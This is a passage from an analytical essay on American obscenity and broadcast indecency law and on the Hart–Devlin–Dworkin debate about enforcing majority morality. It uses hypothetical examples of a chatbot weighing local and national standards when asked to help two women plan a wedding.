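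As part of the defence of the album's value, the political scientist Carlton Long testified that its lyrics drew on African American traditions of boasting, call and response, and "the dozens", a contest of exaggerated insults. Gonzalez was not persuaded. He thought boasting was common to all people and said the insults were typical of adolescent boys. He described the case as a fight between two old enemies, "Anything Goes" and "Enough Already", rather than a dispute about race.

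Charles Freeman, a Black shop owner in Fort Lauderdale, kept selling the album, and deputies arrested him two days after the ruling. They arrested members of the group that same weekend, after an adults-only concert in nearby Hollywood. In October, an all-white jury of six convicted Freeman, and the judge later fined him $1,000. Less than three weeks after the conviction, another Broward County jury acquitted the three performers on trial. The two juries reached opposite verdicts on much the same songs, though one case concerned a recording and the other a concert that officers had taped badly.

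In *Luke Records v. Navarro* (1992), a federal appeals court reversed Gonzalez's finding. The court was willing to assume that he knew local standards well enough to judge prurient interest and offensiveness. But the sheriff's only evidence was the recording, while the group had called experts on its artistic value. The court held that a judge could not decide that music lacked serious value just by listening to it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the sheriff's appeal.

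The part of the Miller test that does not depend on local opinion therefore saved the album. Gonzalez had applied that part badly because he didn't recognise an unfamiliar tradition as art. An AI system could make a similar mistake if its training left it with poor knowledge of a minority's jokes, slang or music, even if its developers had told it to ignore local prejudice.

It is less certain whether race explains the prosecutions over 2 Live Crew's album. Critics pointed out that Florida shops sold crude recordings by the white comedian Andrew Dice Clay without similar trouble. But 2 Live Crew's album was more explicit than most and included lyrics about hurting women during sex, so a sheriff with no racial motive might also have acted. Black women had their own reasons to object to the album, so it is too simple to treat the group as speaking for a whole minority.

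A federal search warrant provides more direct evidence of racial targeting. In *Seeing It, Knowing It*, Elizabeth Glazer (2009) reports the recollections of Paul Abramson, a psychologist who testified in a 1991 case against Knight-Time Entertainment, a large maker of pornographic videos. He recalled that the warrant covered every "interracial and all black" video. The company successfully argued that the government was using race as a prosecution strategy, and the videos seized under that warrant were dropped from the case.

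### Mapplethorpe in Cincinnati

Two days after Freeman's conviction, a jury in Cincinnati acquitted the city's Contemporary Arts Center and its director, Dennis Barrie. They had shown 175 photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe, a gay artist who had died of AIDS the year before. Prosecutors brought charges over seven of the photographs. Five showed men in sadomasochistic acts or poses. The other two showed children with their genitals visible and led to a separate charge under a law on nude images of minors.

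Conditions favoured the prosecution. Cincinnati had a reputation for strict enforcement against pornography. The judge had ruled that jurors should consider the seven pictures separately from the rest of the exhibition, although *Miller* requires them to judge a work as a whole. Few of the jurors had any interest in art. The defence called museum directors and critics, who explained the pictures' composition and Mapplethorpe's standing, while the prosecution offered little expert evidence. The jury acquitted on all charges after deliberating for about two hours. Some jurors said afterwards that they disliked the photographs but accepted the experts' view that they were art.

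The verdict is good evidence that ordinary people can set aside a strong personal reaction, even to images of gay sex, when they are asked a different question. If the jurors had been asked only what people in Cincinnati found offensive, they might well have convicted. The gallery also had the money for an excellent defence and the support of the art world, while a small shop selling unknown photographers' work would have had neither.

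### Does the doctrine itself discriminate?

In a 2008 essay, *When Obscenity Discriminates*, Glazer argued that the Miller test discriminates against gay people even though it does not mention them. Jurors applying the test must decide whether sexual material is offensive, but the test does not require them to disregard whether it shows a same-sex couple, so they can find a scene obscene for being gay as well as for being more explicit than others. Prosecutors who want to win have a reason to choose material that makes the average juror squirm. According to Abramson, the jury in the Knight-Time case looked "aghast and disgusted", particularly by the films of gay men.

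Glazer thinks the effects reach beyond the courts, because private companies draw on obscenity law when they decide what to block. As an illustration, she searched Google Images for "having sex" and counted the pictures of sex among the first twenty results:

| Filter | Heterosexual images | Gay or lesbian images |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 0 |
| Moderate | 8 | 0 |
| None | 8 | 4 |

She also described film scenes that seemed to earn stricter age ratings because the couples were gay. She wanted the Supreme Court to revise the test to distinguish between sex and sexual orientation. She relied mainly on *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), in which the Court struck down laws against private gay sex.

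In *If Obscenity Were to Discriminate* (2008), the law professor Barry McDonald replied that she had not proved any of this. He examined the cases she cited and found no court that had called a work obscene because it was gay. In one case, a Nebraska court found three of 22 pictures in a gay bar obscene. The state law listed homosexuality among the acts it covered, but the court did not rely on that word. McDonald added that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds the government, not Google. A company that hides gay images may do so for reasons unrelated to obscenity law.

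He also questioned the search results, since the gay pictures may have been more explicit. This is a better objection than the small sample size. If the moderate filter had started from the same twelve pictures and removed four at random, it would have had a 1 in 495 chance of removing exactly the four gay ones. So chance is an unlikely explanation, but a difference in explicitness is quite possible. Glazer would have needed to compare gay and straight pictures that were equally explicit, as Harlan tried to do.

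In her reply, Glazer explained why there are no court decisions of the kind McDonald wanted. The doctrine does not forbid jurors to count a work's gay content against it, so a defendant who complains that they did has little chance of succeeding. Courts therefore do not have to decide whether it changed the verdict. She is right that the absence of such rulings proves little, but it also does not show that bias was common.

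McDonald and Glazer disagree less about what the law should say. McDonald accepts that jurors should not treat similar material differently because the people in it are gay ("Smut is smut"). He would expect the Court to make this clear if discrimination were shown to be a problem, whereas Glazer wants the change now. Hernandez, in *The Prurient Investment*, thinks neither change would be enough and proposes ending obscenity's exclusion from First Amendment protection, or at least making courts examine restrictions on sexual speech much more strictly.

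Glazer's proposal is the most practical, because an instruction to ignore sexual orientation places no burden on a fair-minded juror. But nobody can check whether a juror has followed the instruction.

### Why case reports cannot give a rate of bias

To measure bias, researchers would need to know how often sellers of work by and for gay or Black people were punished, compared with sellers of equally explicit work by and for the majority. Case reports cannot show this, because officials chose which works reached a court.

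Suppose a city has 100 gay works and 100 straight ones, all equally explicit. Police charge the sellers of 20 gay works and 4 straight works, and juries convict half of each group. The juries look fair, yet a seller of gay work is five times as likely to be convicted as a seller of straight work. If police also bring weaker cases against sellers of gay work, juries will acquit more of them, and the trial record will seem to favour gay work. This could explain the victories in Los Angeles.

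Many cases also end without a written opinion. A guilty plea leaves little more than an entry in a local court file, and acquittals rarely lead to published decisions. Researchers can see more when a single agency handles many shipments to one shop, as in Canada's Little Sisters case, which concerned customs seizures of books bound for a gay and lesbian bookshop.

Self-censorship leaves even less trace. Historians know about Julber's rules only because he published them. No case report lists the stories that *ONE* rejected, and the Broward shops that withdrew 2 Live Crew's album never became defendants. The developer of a localised chatbot could at least count its refusals by subject and group, though the count would miss questions that people had learned not to ask.

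The cases show that bias against gay people influenced some decisions, and that officials in at least one case sought out material by race. They do not show how common this was. Nor do they show whether local standards produced more of it than a national standard would have, since the officials and judges who acted against *ONE* and Womack were federal.

### Books and drag shows since 2022

A Virginia law lets any citizen ask a court to declare a book obscene, and the judge must consider, among other things, how far the public in that county or city accepts such books. In 2022, Tommy Altman, a Republican candidate for Congress, used the law in Virginia Beach against *Gender Queer*, Maia Kobabe's illustrated memoir about being neither a man nor a woman, and *A Court of Mist and Fury*, Sarah J. Maas's fantasy romance mainly about a man and a woman. In May, a judge found probable cause to think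 both books obscene. In August, Judge Pamela Baskervill dismissed the petitions. She held that they did not allege enough to show obscenity, and that the law was unconstitutional because it restrained speech in advance and could make sellers liable without notice.

Altman's petitions show how one resident can use a local standard to threaten a book's sale to everyone else. They are not clear evidence of hostility to one group, because he also challenged a heterosexual romance.

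Several states have passed laws against sexual performances in front of children, and drag performers consider themselves the target. Florida's 2023 law follows the structure of the Miller test. A child may not attend a show if, among other conditions, it is patently offensive by the standards of the state's adult community for a child of that age. The law covers the "lewd exposure" of false breasts or genitals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds Florida law banning drag shows for children*. It applies even when a parent consents, News From The States reports, so the adult community's standards override the parent's judgment.

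Hamburger Mary's, an Orlando restaurant that held "family friendly" drag shows, challenged the law and won an order blocking it. A three-judge appeals panel agreed in May 2025 that terms such as "lascivious conduct" covered too much speech, but the full court set that decision aside in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida's Drag Show Ban for Minors Gets Full Appeals Rehearing* (2025). In August 2026, the full court ruled 8–5 for the state, which can now enforce the law while the case continues. The majority found the law "rationally related" to protecting children from shows that are obscene for them, as quoted in Jax Today's *Federal appeals court allows Florida to enforce drag show law* (2026). The dissenters objected that performers "must mess around to find out" whether a show is legal, as quoted in Equality Florida's *Eleventh Circuit Court Overturns Injunction Against Anti-Drag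 Law* (2026).

Texas passed a similar law in 2023. The original bill named drag, as the Free Speech Center notes, but the final version refers only to "sexually oriented" performances. Businesses that host them in front of children face fines of $10,000. Judge David Hittner struck the law down that September. An appeals court reversed him in November 2025, finding that most challengers could not sue because they had not shown that they planned a sexually oriented show (The Texas Tribune, 2025). A revised opinion, *Woodlands Pride, Inc. v. Paxton* (Engelhardt, 2026), replaced that one in February 2026, and the law took effect in March. Hittner struck it down again in August (Runnels, 2026, *Texas’ limits on certain drag shows ruled unconstitutional again*).

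The ACLU of Texas, which represents the challengers, welcomed the part of the February ruling that made clear family-friendly drag remained legal. That protects performers on paper, but those whose shows are plainly innocent cannot easily challenge the law in advance, and the officials who enforce it are the people most likely to misjudge those shows. A Tennessee theatre company had the same difficulty. It won at trial, but an appeals court dismissed its case because it had no standing to sue, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, FindLaw reports. Courts may not learn whether such laws fall harder on drag than on other performances until police have started making arrests.

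## Did broadcast decency rules avoid the problem by using a national standard?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, can fine them for indecency. It applies the community standard of an average viewer or listener, not that of any particular town. In principle, this stops a hostile town from imposing its views on a minority and stops officials from seeking out places with conservative juries.

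The rule grew out of a single complaint. At about 2 p.m. on 30 October 1973, a New York station owned by the Pacifica Foundation played "Filthy Words", a 12-minute monologue by the comedian George Carlin. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, as published by FindLaw, a man wrote to the FCC a few weeks later that he had heard the monologue while driving with his young son. He said he could perhaps understand selling the record for private use, but not broadcasting it.

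In 1975, the FCC found the monologue indecent. This was the first time it had used its power against speech that was indecent but not obscene, according to the Second Circuit's decision in *Fox Television Stations, Inc. v. FCC* (2010). Another federal appeals court ruled against the FCC because the agency's definition of indecency would also cover Shakespeare's plays and passages from the Bible. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). Justice Stevens reasoned that broadcasts enter every home and reach children too young to read. He compared indecency to a nuisance, like "a pig in the parlor instead of the barnyard". Two justices who agreed with the result added that the FCC had no "unrestricted license" to keep whatever might offend adults off the air.

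### The average viewer

The FCC's *Industry Guidance On the Commission's Case Law Interpreting 18 U.S.C. § 1464* (2001) explains how the agency applies the rule. The material must first describe or show sexual or excretory organs or activities. It must also be "patently offensive as measured by contemporary community standards for the broadcast medium". To judge offensiveness, the FCC considers how explicit the material is, whether it dwells on the subject, and whether it panders, titillates or aims to shock. The test borrows some words from obscenity law but differs from it in most other ways:

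| | Obscenity | Broadcast indecency |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sexual conduct that the law specifically defines | Sexual or excretory organs or activities |
| Must it appeal to prurient interest? | Yes | No |
| Serious value | Always protects the work | One consideration among several |
| Whose standard | The local community's, except on value | An average broadcast viewer's or listener's |
| Who usually decides | A jury | FCC staff and commissioners |
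| Effect | Illegal to broadcast at any hour | Legal between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. |

The FCC says that its standard "is not a local one". It bases this on *Hamling*, even though that case was about jurors' local knowledge. *Hamling* did not require a precise geographic area, so the FCC concluded that it could use a standard for broadcasting generally.

Jurors live among the people whose views they have to consider, but commissioners have to imagine a viewer who could live anywhere in the country. The 2001 statement doesn't include a method, such as a survey, for finding out what that viewer thinks.

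The FCC's enforcement has also changed much faster than public opinion probably has, even though the standard was supposedly the average viewer's throughout. After *Pacifica*, the agency pursued only the seven words in Carlin's monologue and took no action against any station until 1987, when it returned to its broader definition. Fines rose from $440,000 in 2003 to about $8 million in 2004. Samaha (2010) observes in *The Story of FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* that the law lets the government relax and tighten its position from one administration to the next.

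### Familiar and unfamiliar programmes

The 2001 statement lists dozens of rulings, including one on KNON, a Dallas station that played "I Want to Be a Homosexual" in mid-afternoon. The song describes oral sex crudely and repeats insults for gay men. KNON argued that the song was political speech challenging people who use such insults. FCC staff answered that the station could have played it late at night, and KNON eventually paid a reduced fine.

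A comparison with similar heterosexual material, like the one Justice Harlan made in the Womack case, gives little sign of prejudice here, because FCC staff also acted against crude songs about sex between men and women. One, played by a Los Angeles station, was "You Suck", in which a woman criticises her partner's technique.

The rulings suggest that a programme did better if officials recognised its type. The FCC cleared talk shows hosted by Oprah Winfrey and Geraldo Rivera in which guests gave frank advice about sex. It also cleared a news report in which the gangster John Gotti used one expletive ten times in seven sentences. But a Miami station paid a fine for "Penis Envy", a comic song in which a woman imagines the advantages of being a man. FCC staff said that humour was no absolute defence. The FCC seems to have tolerated satire less than news or expert advice, although the comparison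 is imperfect because the song was cruder than the talk shows.

The same pattern appeared in two better-known decisions. The FCC allowed *Saving Private Ryan*, Steven Spielberg's film about the Second World War, to keep its many expletives because they were integral to its realism. But it ruled that the expletives in *The Blues*, a documentary with interviews of musicians, were indecent because the documentary could have served its educational purpose without them.

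The Second Circuit wondered how swearing could be more essential to the realism of a fictional film than to interviews with real people. The court found it "hard not to speculate" that the FCC was more comfortable with a mainstream film with "a familiar cultural milieu" than with a documentary about "an outsider genre of musical experience".

The judges presented this as a suspicion. They had no reason to think the FCC was deliberately suppressing particular points of view, and they allowed that the two decisions might have an innocent explanation. They worried that the policy contained nothing to prevent discrimination. If the suspicion is right, the FCC made much the same mistake as Judge Gonzalez, who saw little art in 2 Live Crew's album. A national standard does nothing to prevent this mistake and could make it more likely. People in a city with a strong blues tradition would probably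 understand its musicians' speech better than the average viewer nationwide would.

### The *Fox* litigation

The lawsuit arose from the FCC's decision to punish single expletives. At the 2003 Golden Globe Awards, the singer Bono used one on live television to say how pleased he was. FCC staff rejected complaints about it, but the Parents Television Council, a campaign group against indecency, appealed to the commissioners, who granted the appeal in 2004. The FCC then applied the new policy to other programmes, including two music award shows on Fox.

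The Second Circuit struck down the FCC's entire indecency policy in 2010 because it was too vague. The FCC had ruled that "bullshit" was patently offensive and "dickhead" was not, and had explained the difference mainly by repeating its test. When a judge asked whether a programme warning teenagers about sex before marriage would be legal, the agency's lawyer could only say, "I suspect it would."

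Broadcasters had responded by censoring themselves, and such decisions, like the stories that *ONE* rejected, never appear among a regulator's rulings. Writers changed an episode of the medical drama *House* because they feared that the FCC would object to a character's psychiatric troubles over his sexuality. Fox did not rerun an episode of *That '70s Show* about masturbation, though the episode never showed the act and later won an award for its honest treatment of sexual health. A Vermont station refused to broadcast a political debate because one of the candidates had sworn on air before.

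The FCC objected that the judges had gone far beyond single expletives, and that the Supreme Court in *Pacifica* had approved its attention to context. In 2012, the Supreme Court set aside the Second Circuit's decision but still ruled for the broadcasters, on the narrower ground that the FCC had not given Fox and ABC fair notice that their broadcasts could break the rules. The Court said it therefore "need not address the First Amendment implications" of the policy (quoted in Richard and Weinert, 2013, *Punting in the First Amendment's Red Zone*). It never decided whether the FCC could treat a war film and a blues documentary differently.

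Afterwards, the FCC pursued only "egregious" cases. It dismissed more than a million complaints, about 70 per cent of its backlog, according to Next TV's *PTC Outraged By FCC's 'Egregious' Approach to Indecency Enforcement*.

### Who complains

The FCC acts on public complaints about indecency rather than monitoring broadcasts itself, so the people who complain largely decide which programmes it examines.

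In February 2004, FCC chairman Michael Powell told senators that indecency complaints had risen from about 14,000 in 2002 to more than 240,000 in 2003. He called this "a dramatic rise in public concern and outrage". That December, *Activists Dominate Content Complaints* (Shields, 2004) reported an FCC estimate that the Parents Television Council had filed 99.8 per cent of the 2003 complaints. The figure for 2004 up to early October was 99.9 per cent, excluding complaints about the Super Bowl broadcast that briefly showed Janet Jackson's breast.

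Shields did not explain how the FCC traced complaints to the group, and the totals themselves are uncertain. Belmas, Love and Foy (2007), in *In the Dark*, cite an FCC count of 166,683 complaints for 2003, far below Powell's figure. The Technology Liberation Front's *Questions about FCC indecency numbers* (2005), a critic's account, describes two changes in the counting, both of which it says the council had urged:

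- From July 2003, the FCC counted every computer-generated complaint from a campaign separately. Before that, it had counted them as one.
- From early 2004, it could count the same complaint several times if the sender had addressed it to several FCC offices.

Part of the rise that Powell reported therefore came from a new way of counting. If the 99.8 per cent estimate is right, people outside the council sent about 480 complaints in 2003 based on Powell's total, or about 330 based on the lower total. In 2000 and 2001, the FCC received fewer than 350 a year from all sources. The rest of the country may have complained about as much as before.

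*Breasts, butts, backs....oh my!* (Crawford, 2004) reported that the council disputed the FCC's data and called for a congressional investigation of the agency. The council also rejected the suggestion that a small minority was behind the complaints, but its own figure for a later month fit the estimate well. It said it had filed 23,542 complaints in July 2005, and the FCC counted 23,547 in all, according to Next TV's *PTC Drives Spike In Smut Gripes*.

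The council, which claimed more than a million members, could reasonably reply that a person who sends a ready-made form may be just as offended as one who writes a letter. But some senders may not have seen what they complained about. When the FCC proposed a $3.3 million fine over an episode of the crime drama *Without a Trace*, CBS's affiliated stations examined the 4,211 emailed complaints. According to Adweek, the stations said that all the complaints had come through two campaign groups' websites and that only two senders claimed to have watched the episode. The stations wanted to avoid the fine, so they had good reason to look for weaknesses in the complaints.

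In *Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, the council's founder, Bozell (2005), claimed to speak for "the vast majority of Americans". He also offered better evidence than the forms, citing a Pew Research Center poll in which 75 per cent wanted tighter enforcement of the rules on broadcast content, particularly when children were likely to be watching, and 69 per cent wanted higher fines. The poll supports his claim that strict enforcement was popular, but it doesn't show which programmes most people would have punished, which is what the FCC has to decide.

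Complaints did not determine the outcome, either. The FCC rejected many from the council, including one about "sexual innuendo dealing with homosexuality" in the comedy *Arrested Development*, according to TV Technology's *FCC Rebuffs Indecency Complaints*. Belmas and colleagues obtained 261 complaints that the FCC had denied in 2004, most of them from individuals. Nine concerned homosexual content, 86 sexual content in general, and 74 profanity. Because the sample contains only denials, it cannot show whether complaints about gay content succeeded more often than others.

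The procedure was hard on people who complained alone. The FCC turned down 36 of the 261 complaints because the sender had not supplied enough context. One Florida father waited 204 days to learn that he should send a recording, a transcript or detailed extracts of the cartoons that had upset him. An organised group can prepare such material in advance. *Live or Die by FCC Indecency Complaints?* (2010) argues that political actors use complaints to show their strength. On that view, the number of complaints measures how well a group can mobilise its supporters and is weak evidence of what an average viewer thinks.

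An AI developer would face the same difficulty if it adjusted a chatbot based on which replies users report. A campaign against same-sex marriage could produce most of the reports about wedding advice, even if most people in the country were content with the answers.

### Ratings and gender identity

Since 2000, new televisions of 13 inches or more in the United States have contained a V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by their rating. This avoids the problem of combining many people's standards, since each household can apply its own. But somebody still has to rate the programmes, and the television industry does this under guidelines that a monitoring board oversees.

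On 22 April 2026, the FCC opened a review of these ratings. According to the Radio & Television Business Report's *FCC Wants Input on TV Parental Guidelines Age Ratings*, the FCC said in its notice that parents had complained about "controversial gender identity issues" in children's programmes. The Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) says the FCC is asking whether programmes with such themes should carry a warning or lose ratings that mark them as suitable for children or general audiences. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, was still defending the review in September, when he accused House Democrats of wanting to keep parents uninformed (Hearn, 2026, *Carr Slams House Democrats Opposed to Alerting Parents to LGBTQ Content*).

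Each side says it represents the public. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC, 2026), a conservative research centre, supports the review. It argues that industry insiders and advocates of "gender ideology" dominate the monitoring board, and it wants seats for parents and people of faith. A letter from 68 members of Congress, published by the Congressional Equality Caucus (2026), cites a survey in which 78 per cent of non-LGBTQI+ Americans said everyone deserves to feel represented in media. Most people could hold that view and still want a label on some children's programmes, so the survey does not settle the dispute. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB, 2026) defends the present system in its filed comments, which say that spot checks have led to only about two rating changes a year since 2020. That could mean that the ratings are consistent or that the checks are lenient.

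A warning label for gender identity would take the FCC beyond anything its indecency rule allows, though supporters can fairly say that a label bans nothing and leaves the decision to parents. A programme cannot be indecent unless it describes or shows sexual or excretory organs or activities, so one in which a transgender character goes to school and does homework is not indecent, however many viewers object. The label could apply to that programme merely because the character is transgender. Markey, who wrote the House version of the V-chip law, argues that the law gave the FCC no authority to rate programmes by their political or religious content.

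### What a larger community changes

Suppose a country consists of three towns of equal size, where 80, 40 and 10 per cent of residents think a chatbot should not help two women plan a wedding. If each town's majority decides, couples in the first town get no help. Letting the national majority decide protects them from their neighbours, and couples everywhere get help, because only 43 per cent of the country objects.

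Now suppose the figures are 80, 60 and 30 per cent. About 57 per cent of the country objects, so under a national standard the brides are refused help even in the third town, where 70 per cent of people would allow it. Under local standards, they could at least have moved there to get it. A developer that treats a whole country as one community therefore protects the brides only if most of the country would allow the help, and only if the developer has measured that opinion instead of counting complaints.

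## When should a majority's moral view be refused effect?

The two brides would be safer under a rule that gives some majority views no effect, however many people hold them. Philosophers and judges have looked for such a rule. The philosophers' dispute began in 1957, when a British government committee led by John Wolfenden recommended decriminalizing gay sex between consenting adults in private. The committee wrote that there must remain a realm of private morality that is "not the law's business".

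### Devlin's case for enforcing morality

Patrick Devlin, an English judge, admired the committee's principle and planned a lecture on how to apply it to the rest of the criminal law. While preparing the lecture, he decided the principle was wrong. He gave the lecture in 1959, and Burra's *HUL 360* (2018), a university course packet, reprints it.

Devlin argued that a society is a community of ideas, including ideas about how its members should live, and that it falls apart if they lose basic agreement about good and evil. He reasoned that a shared morality is as necessary as a government, so a state that may punish treason may also punish immorality. He thought English law already did this, because a murderer cannot plead that the victim consented. Devlin could explain that rule only by supposing that the law protects a moral principle as well as the victim. He concluded that nobody can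 set theoretical limits to the state's power to legislate against immorality.

Devlin proposed to identify a society's morality by reference to "the man in the jury box", not by counting heads. He counted as immoral only what twelve people drawn at random could be expected to condemn unanimously after discussion. This test is much stricter than asking what offends an average person. If 80 per cent of people condemn something, the chance that twelve random jurors all condemn it before discussion is about 7 per cent. If 95 per cent condemn it, the chance is still only about 54 per cent.

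Devlin's juror "is not expected to reason about anything", and may judge largely by feeling. Devlin required "a real feeling of reprobation" rather than dislike, and he took disgust that was "deeply felt and not manufactured" as a good sign that tolerance was near its limit. He also wanted lawmakers to allow as much freedom as society could safely bear, to respect privacy, and to act slowly because tolerance changes from one generation to the next. On homosexuality, he said people should ask themselves calmly whether they considered it "a vice so abominable that its mere presence is an offence". If they truly did, he did not see how anyone could deny society the right to eradicate it.

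Many later writers, including Ball, have taken this to mean Devlin thought public condemnation was enough to justify the existing law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law* corrects them. In 1965, Devlin joined other senior judges in publicly urging Parliament to decriminalise gay sex, because he did not think public feeling against it was strong or widespread enough. As late as 1983, only 17 per cent of British people said gay sex was not wrong at all, and the figure was probably lower in Devlin's day, so his threshold was very high. Still, a sufficiently disgusted public could remove any protection it gave gay men.

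### Hart's reply

H.L.A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, distinguished positive morality, the moral opinions a group holds, from critical morality, the principles by which people can judge those opinions. Hart objected that Devlin would let a society enforce its conventional views even if they rested on ignorance or prejudice.

Bassham (2012), in *Legislating Morality*, describes Hart's reply as a choice between three readings of Devlin, none of which works:

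- Society may really collapse if it stops enforcing its morality. This is a claim about facts, and Devlin offered almost no evidence for it. Several European countries had long allowed gay sex, despite strong public disapproval, without falling apart.
- A society may simply be its shared morality, by definition. Then any moral change replaces one society with another, but this does not make the change bad.
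- The majority may have a right to preserve a moral environment that it values. Devlin never defended this version at length, and Hart never fully answered it.

Devlin replied that he thought any departure from shared morality could threaten society, not that every departure did. Bassham accepts this as a reason not to rule out a law in advance. But a legislator who wants to punish people needs evidence that their conduct is a serious threat, and Devlin did not supply it.

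Hart also wrote that if a society mainly devoted itself to the cruel persecution of a racial or religious minority, its disintegration might be morally better than its continued existence. Some societies condemned association between white and Black people as immoral and punished it by law, but agreement within them did not settle whether they were right to do so.

In a passage Ball quotes, Hart wanted legislators to ask whether general morality rests on "ignorance, superstition, or misunderstanding". They should also ask whether people wrongly believe that those they condemn are dangerous in other ways, and whether people understand the misery and blackmail that punishment causes. A developer could put the same questions to a town that objects to the brides' wedding. However, Hart gave no procedure for deciding which answers are good enough.

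*Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited* notes that in a 2013 journal issue marking fifty years since Hart's book on the subject, well over half of the contributors thought Devlin had the better argument. One of Devlin's points has held up better than his warning about collapse. Judges punish a person who kills out of greed more than one who kills out of mercy, although both victims are dead, so the law seems to punish wickedness as well as harm. In *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg (1987) responds by comparing the law to football. The game exists for exercise and entertainment, not to make players virtuous, yet referees penalize a deliberate foul more severely than an accidental one because that is fair. Similarly, a legal system that aims only to prevent harm can consider blame in sentencing.

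According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, philosophers who now defend the legal enforcement of morality treat the wrongness of an act as a reason to punish it, which privacy, liberty or bad side effects can outweigh. But most of them reject Devlin's account of morality, in which wrongness depends on what the community condemns. This matters for deference to local standards because, if an act has to be wrong and not merely widely condemned, the majority's opinion has no authority of its own.

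### Dworkin's tests for a moral conviction

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took the third reading of Devlin more seriously. In "Liberty and Moralism" (available in Polish as *Wolność a moralizm*; Dworkin, 1966), he assumed for the sake of argument that a majority may protect its institutions against conduct it disapproves of on moral grounds, and then asked what counts as a moral ground.

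An anthropologist can describe any set of attitudes as a group's morality, and in this sense Nazi Germany had one. People also use the word more strictly. Dworkin imagines a voter who opposes a candidate for being gay. A listener who sees nothing wrong with homosexuality may still respect the vote if it comes from a moral position, but not if it comes from dislike. To show that it is a moral position, the voter has to give a reason, and four kinds of reason do not qualify:

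| What disqualifies the reason | What it means | Dworkin's example |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | It treats people as morally inferior for traits they cannot help | Gay men are not real men |
| Mere emotion | It reports a feeling that the speaker cannot justify | The sight of them is sickening |
| Rationalisation | It makes a factual claim too implausible to meet the speaker's usual standards of evidence | Gay sex weakens the body |
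| Parroting | It only repeats what others believe | Everyone knows it is a sin |

A reason that passes these tests must also fit the voter's other beliefs. Someone who cites the Bible has to accept its other prohibitions or give a principle for the exceptions. If he excuses sex outside marriage because it is now common, but doesn't believe that wrong acts become right when enough people do them, the Bible is not his real reason. He may instead say that gay sex is wrong in itself, but then he has to accept the same kind of claim about other acts, and most people would call it arbitrary to condemn swimming or photography without any further reason.

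Dworkin concludes that Devlin's shared morality might consist largely of attitudes that fail these tests. A legislator who enforces it without checking people's reasons cannot claim to be following the community's moral convictions. The same applies to a developer who surveys a town and asks only whether people find a wedding between two women acceptable.

The tests do not fully protect the brides, though, because a neighbour with a consistent religious doctrine of marriage would pass them. Bassham makes this objection to Dworkin, whose argument allows laws based on genuine moral conviction. He prefers the view of Feinberg and another philosopher, Andrew Altman, that individual rights outrank the majority's wish for a particular moral environment. A state may not restrict somebody's religion just because that religion could subtly change the moral climate, even if the people who fear the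 change are sincere.

### Leaving out preferences about other people's lives

Dworkin later proposed a filter based on whom a preference concerns, whatever the reasons behind it. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, about what a person will have or do, from external preferences, about what other people will have or do. He used the distinction to criticize utilitarianism, the theory that the best policy is the one that satisfies people's preferences most overall. If a hospital has too little medicine, a sick man's wish to receive it is a personal preference, while a healthy racist's wish that white patients get it first is an external one. Counting the racist's wish gives Black patients less medicine because somebody else thinks they deserve less, which violates the theory's principle that everyone counts equally.

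John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, proposed a narrower exclusion in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). In his theory, the social value of a policy is the average of its values to the people it affects. He left out antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, but still counted the other preferences of the people who held them. He argued that people's moral obligations to one another rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else.

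The two filters differ in how they treat an invented case in which a town's residents are affected by a chatbot's refusal to help two brides with their wedding. The refusal gives 60 neighbours 1 point of satisfaction each, while the brides each lose 20 and three friends who want the wedding to go well for the couple each lose 2.

| Rule | Whose preferences count | Total value of refusing | Result |
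|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | Everyone's | 60 − 40 − 6 = 14 | Refuse |
| Dworkin | The brides' | −40 | Help |
| Harsanyi, if all 60 neighbours are hostile | The brides' and friends' | −40 − 6 = −46 | Help |
| Harsanyi, if 10 are hostile and 50 fear for the brides' souls | The brides', friends' and 50 neighbours' | 50 − 40 − 6 = 4 | Refuse |

Under Harsanyi's rule, the result depends on the neighbours' motives, which are hard to know and easy to disguise. Dworkin's rule avoids this problem but also excludes kind wishes, including those of the friends and of voters who want better care for disabled people they will never meet. Harsanyi later agreed that all external preferences should be left out.

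Dworkin's line is not always easy to draw. A neighbour who says "I don't want to see two brides outside my church" is describing his own experience, but he would not mind seeing a bride and a groom. Dworkin recognised this difficulty in a white student's wish for white classmates, which is about the student's own education yet usually depends on racial prejudice. If the filter lets such wishes through, prejudice is counted as personal taste. To exclude them, somebody has to work out why people hold them.

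### Does a filter only substitute the filterer's morality?

A defender of the majority can object that these rules merely transfer power to whichever philosopher, judge or company decides which opinions are prejudice, and that the decider will probably find more prejudice in opinions it dislikes. Dworkin expected this objection. He replied that people also disagree about who is jealous, but this doesn't show that jealousy is unreal or that the word only expresses dislike.

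Dworkin's tests answer the claim that prejudice is just a label, but their results can still depend on who applies them, more so for some tests than others. Anyone can check whether a factual claim is absurd, or whether a neighbour who cites scripture against two women marrying also objects to second marriages after divorce. The test for prejudice needs more judgement. Dworkin takes its rules from shared conventions about which traits may count against a person, so it works badly where those conventions are themselves prejudiced. A town that thinks people choose to be gay, for example, will not accept that his rule against blaming people for traits they cannot help applies to gay people.

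The objection applies most strongly to Harsanyi's filter, because using it requires judging people's motives. It applies least to Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences, since drawing that distinction usually requires knowing only whose life a preference concerns. But adopting the distinction still depends on a moral belief that people should not lose out because others think less of them.

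Any rule for handling a majority's moral views involves moral choices. Hart pointed out that whether a society may enforce its morality is itself a moral question, so a developer who simply follows the majority has answered it too. The objection that filtering these views requires moral choices is a better argument for making filters open to inspection than for having none. Courts have some advantage here, because judges have to publish their reasons and losing parties can often appeal.

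### The American rule against private bias

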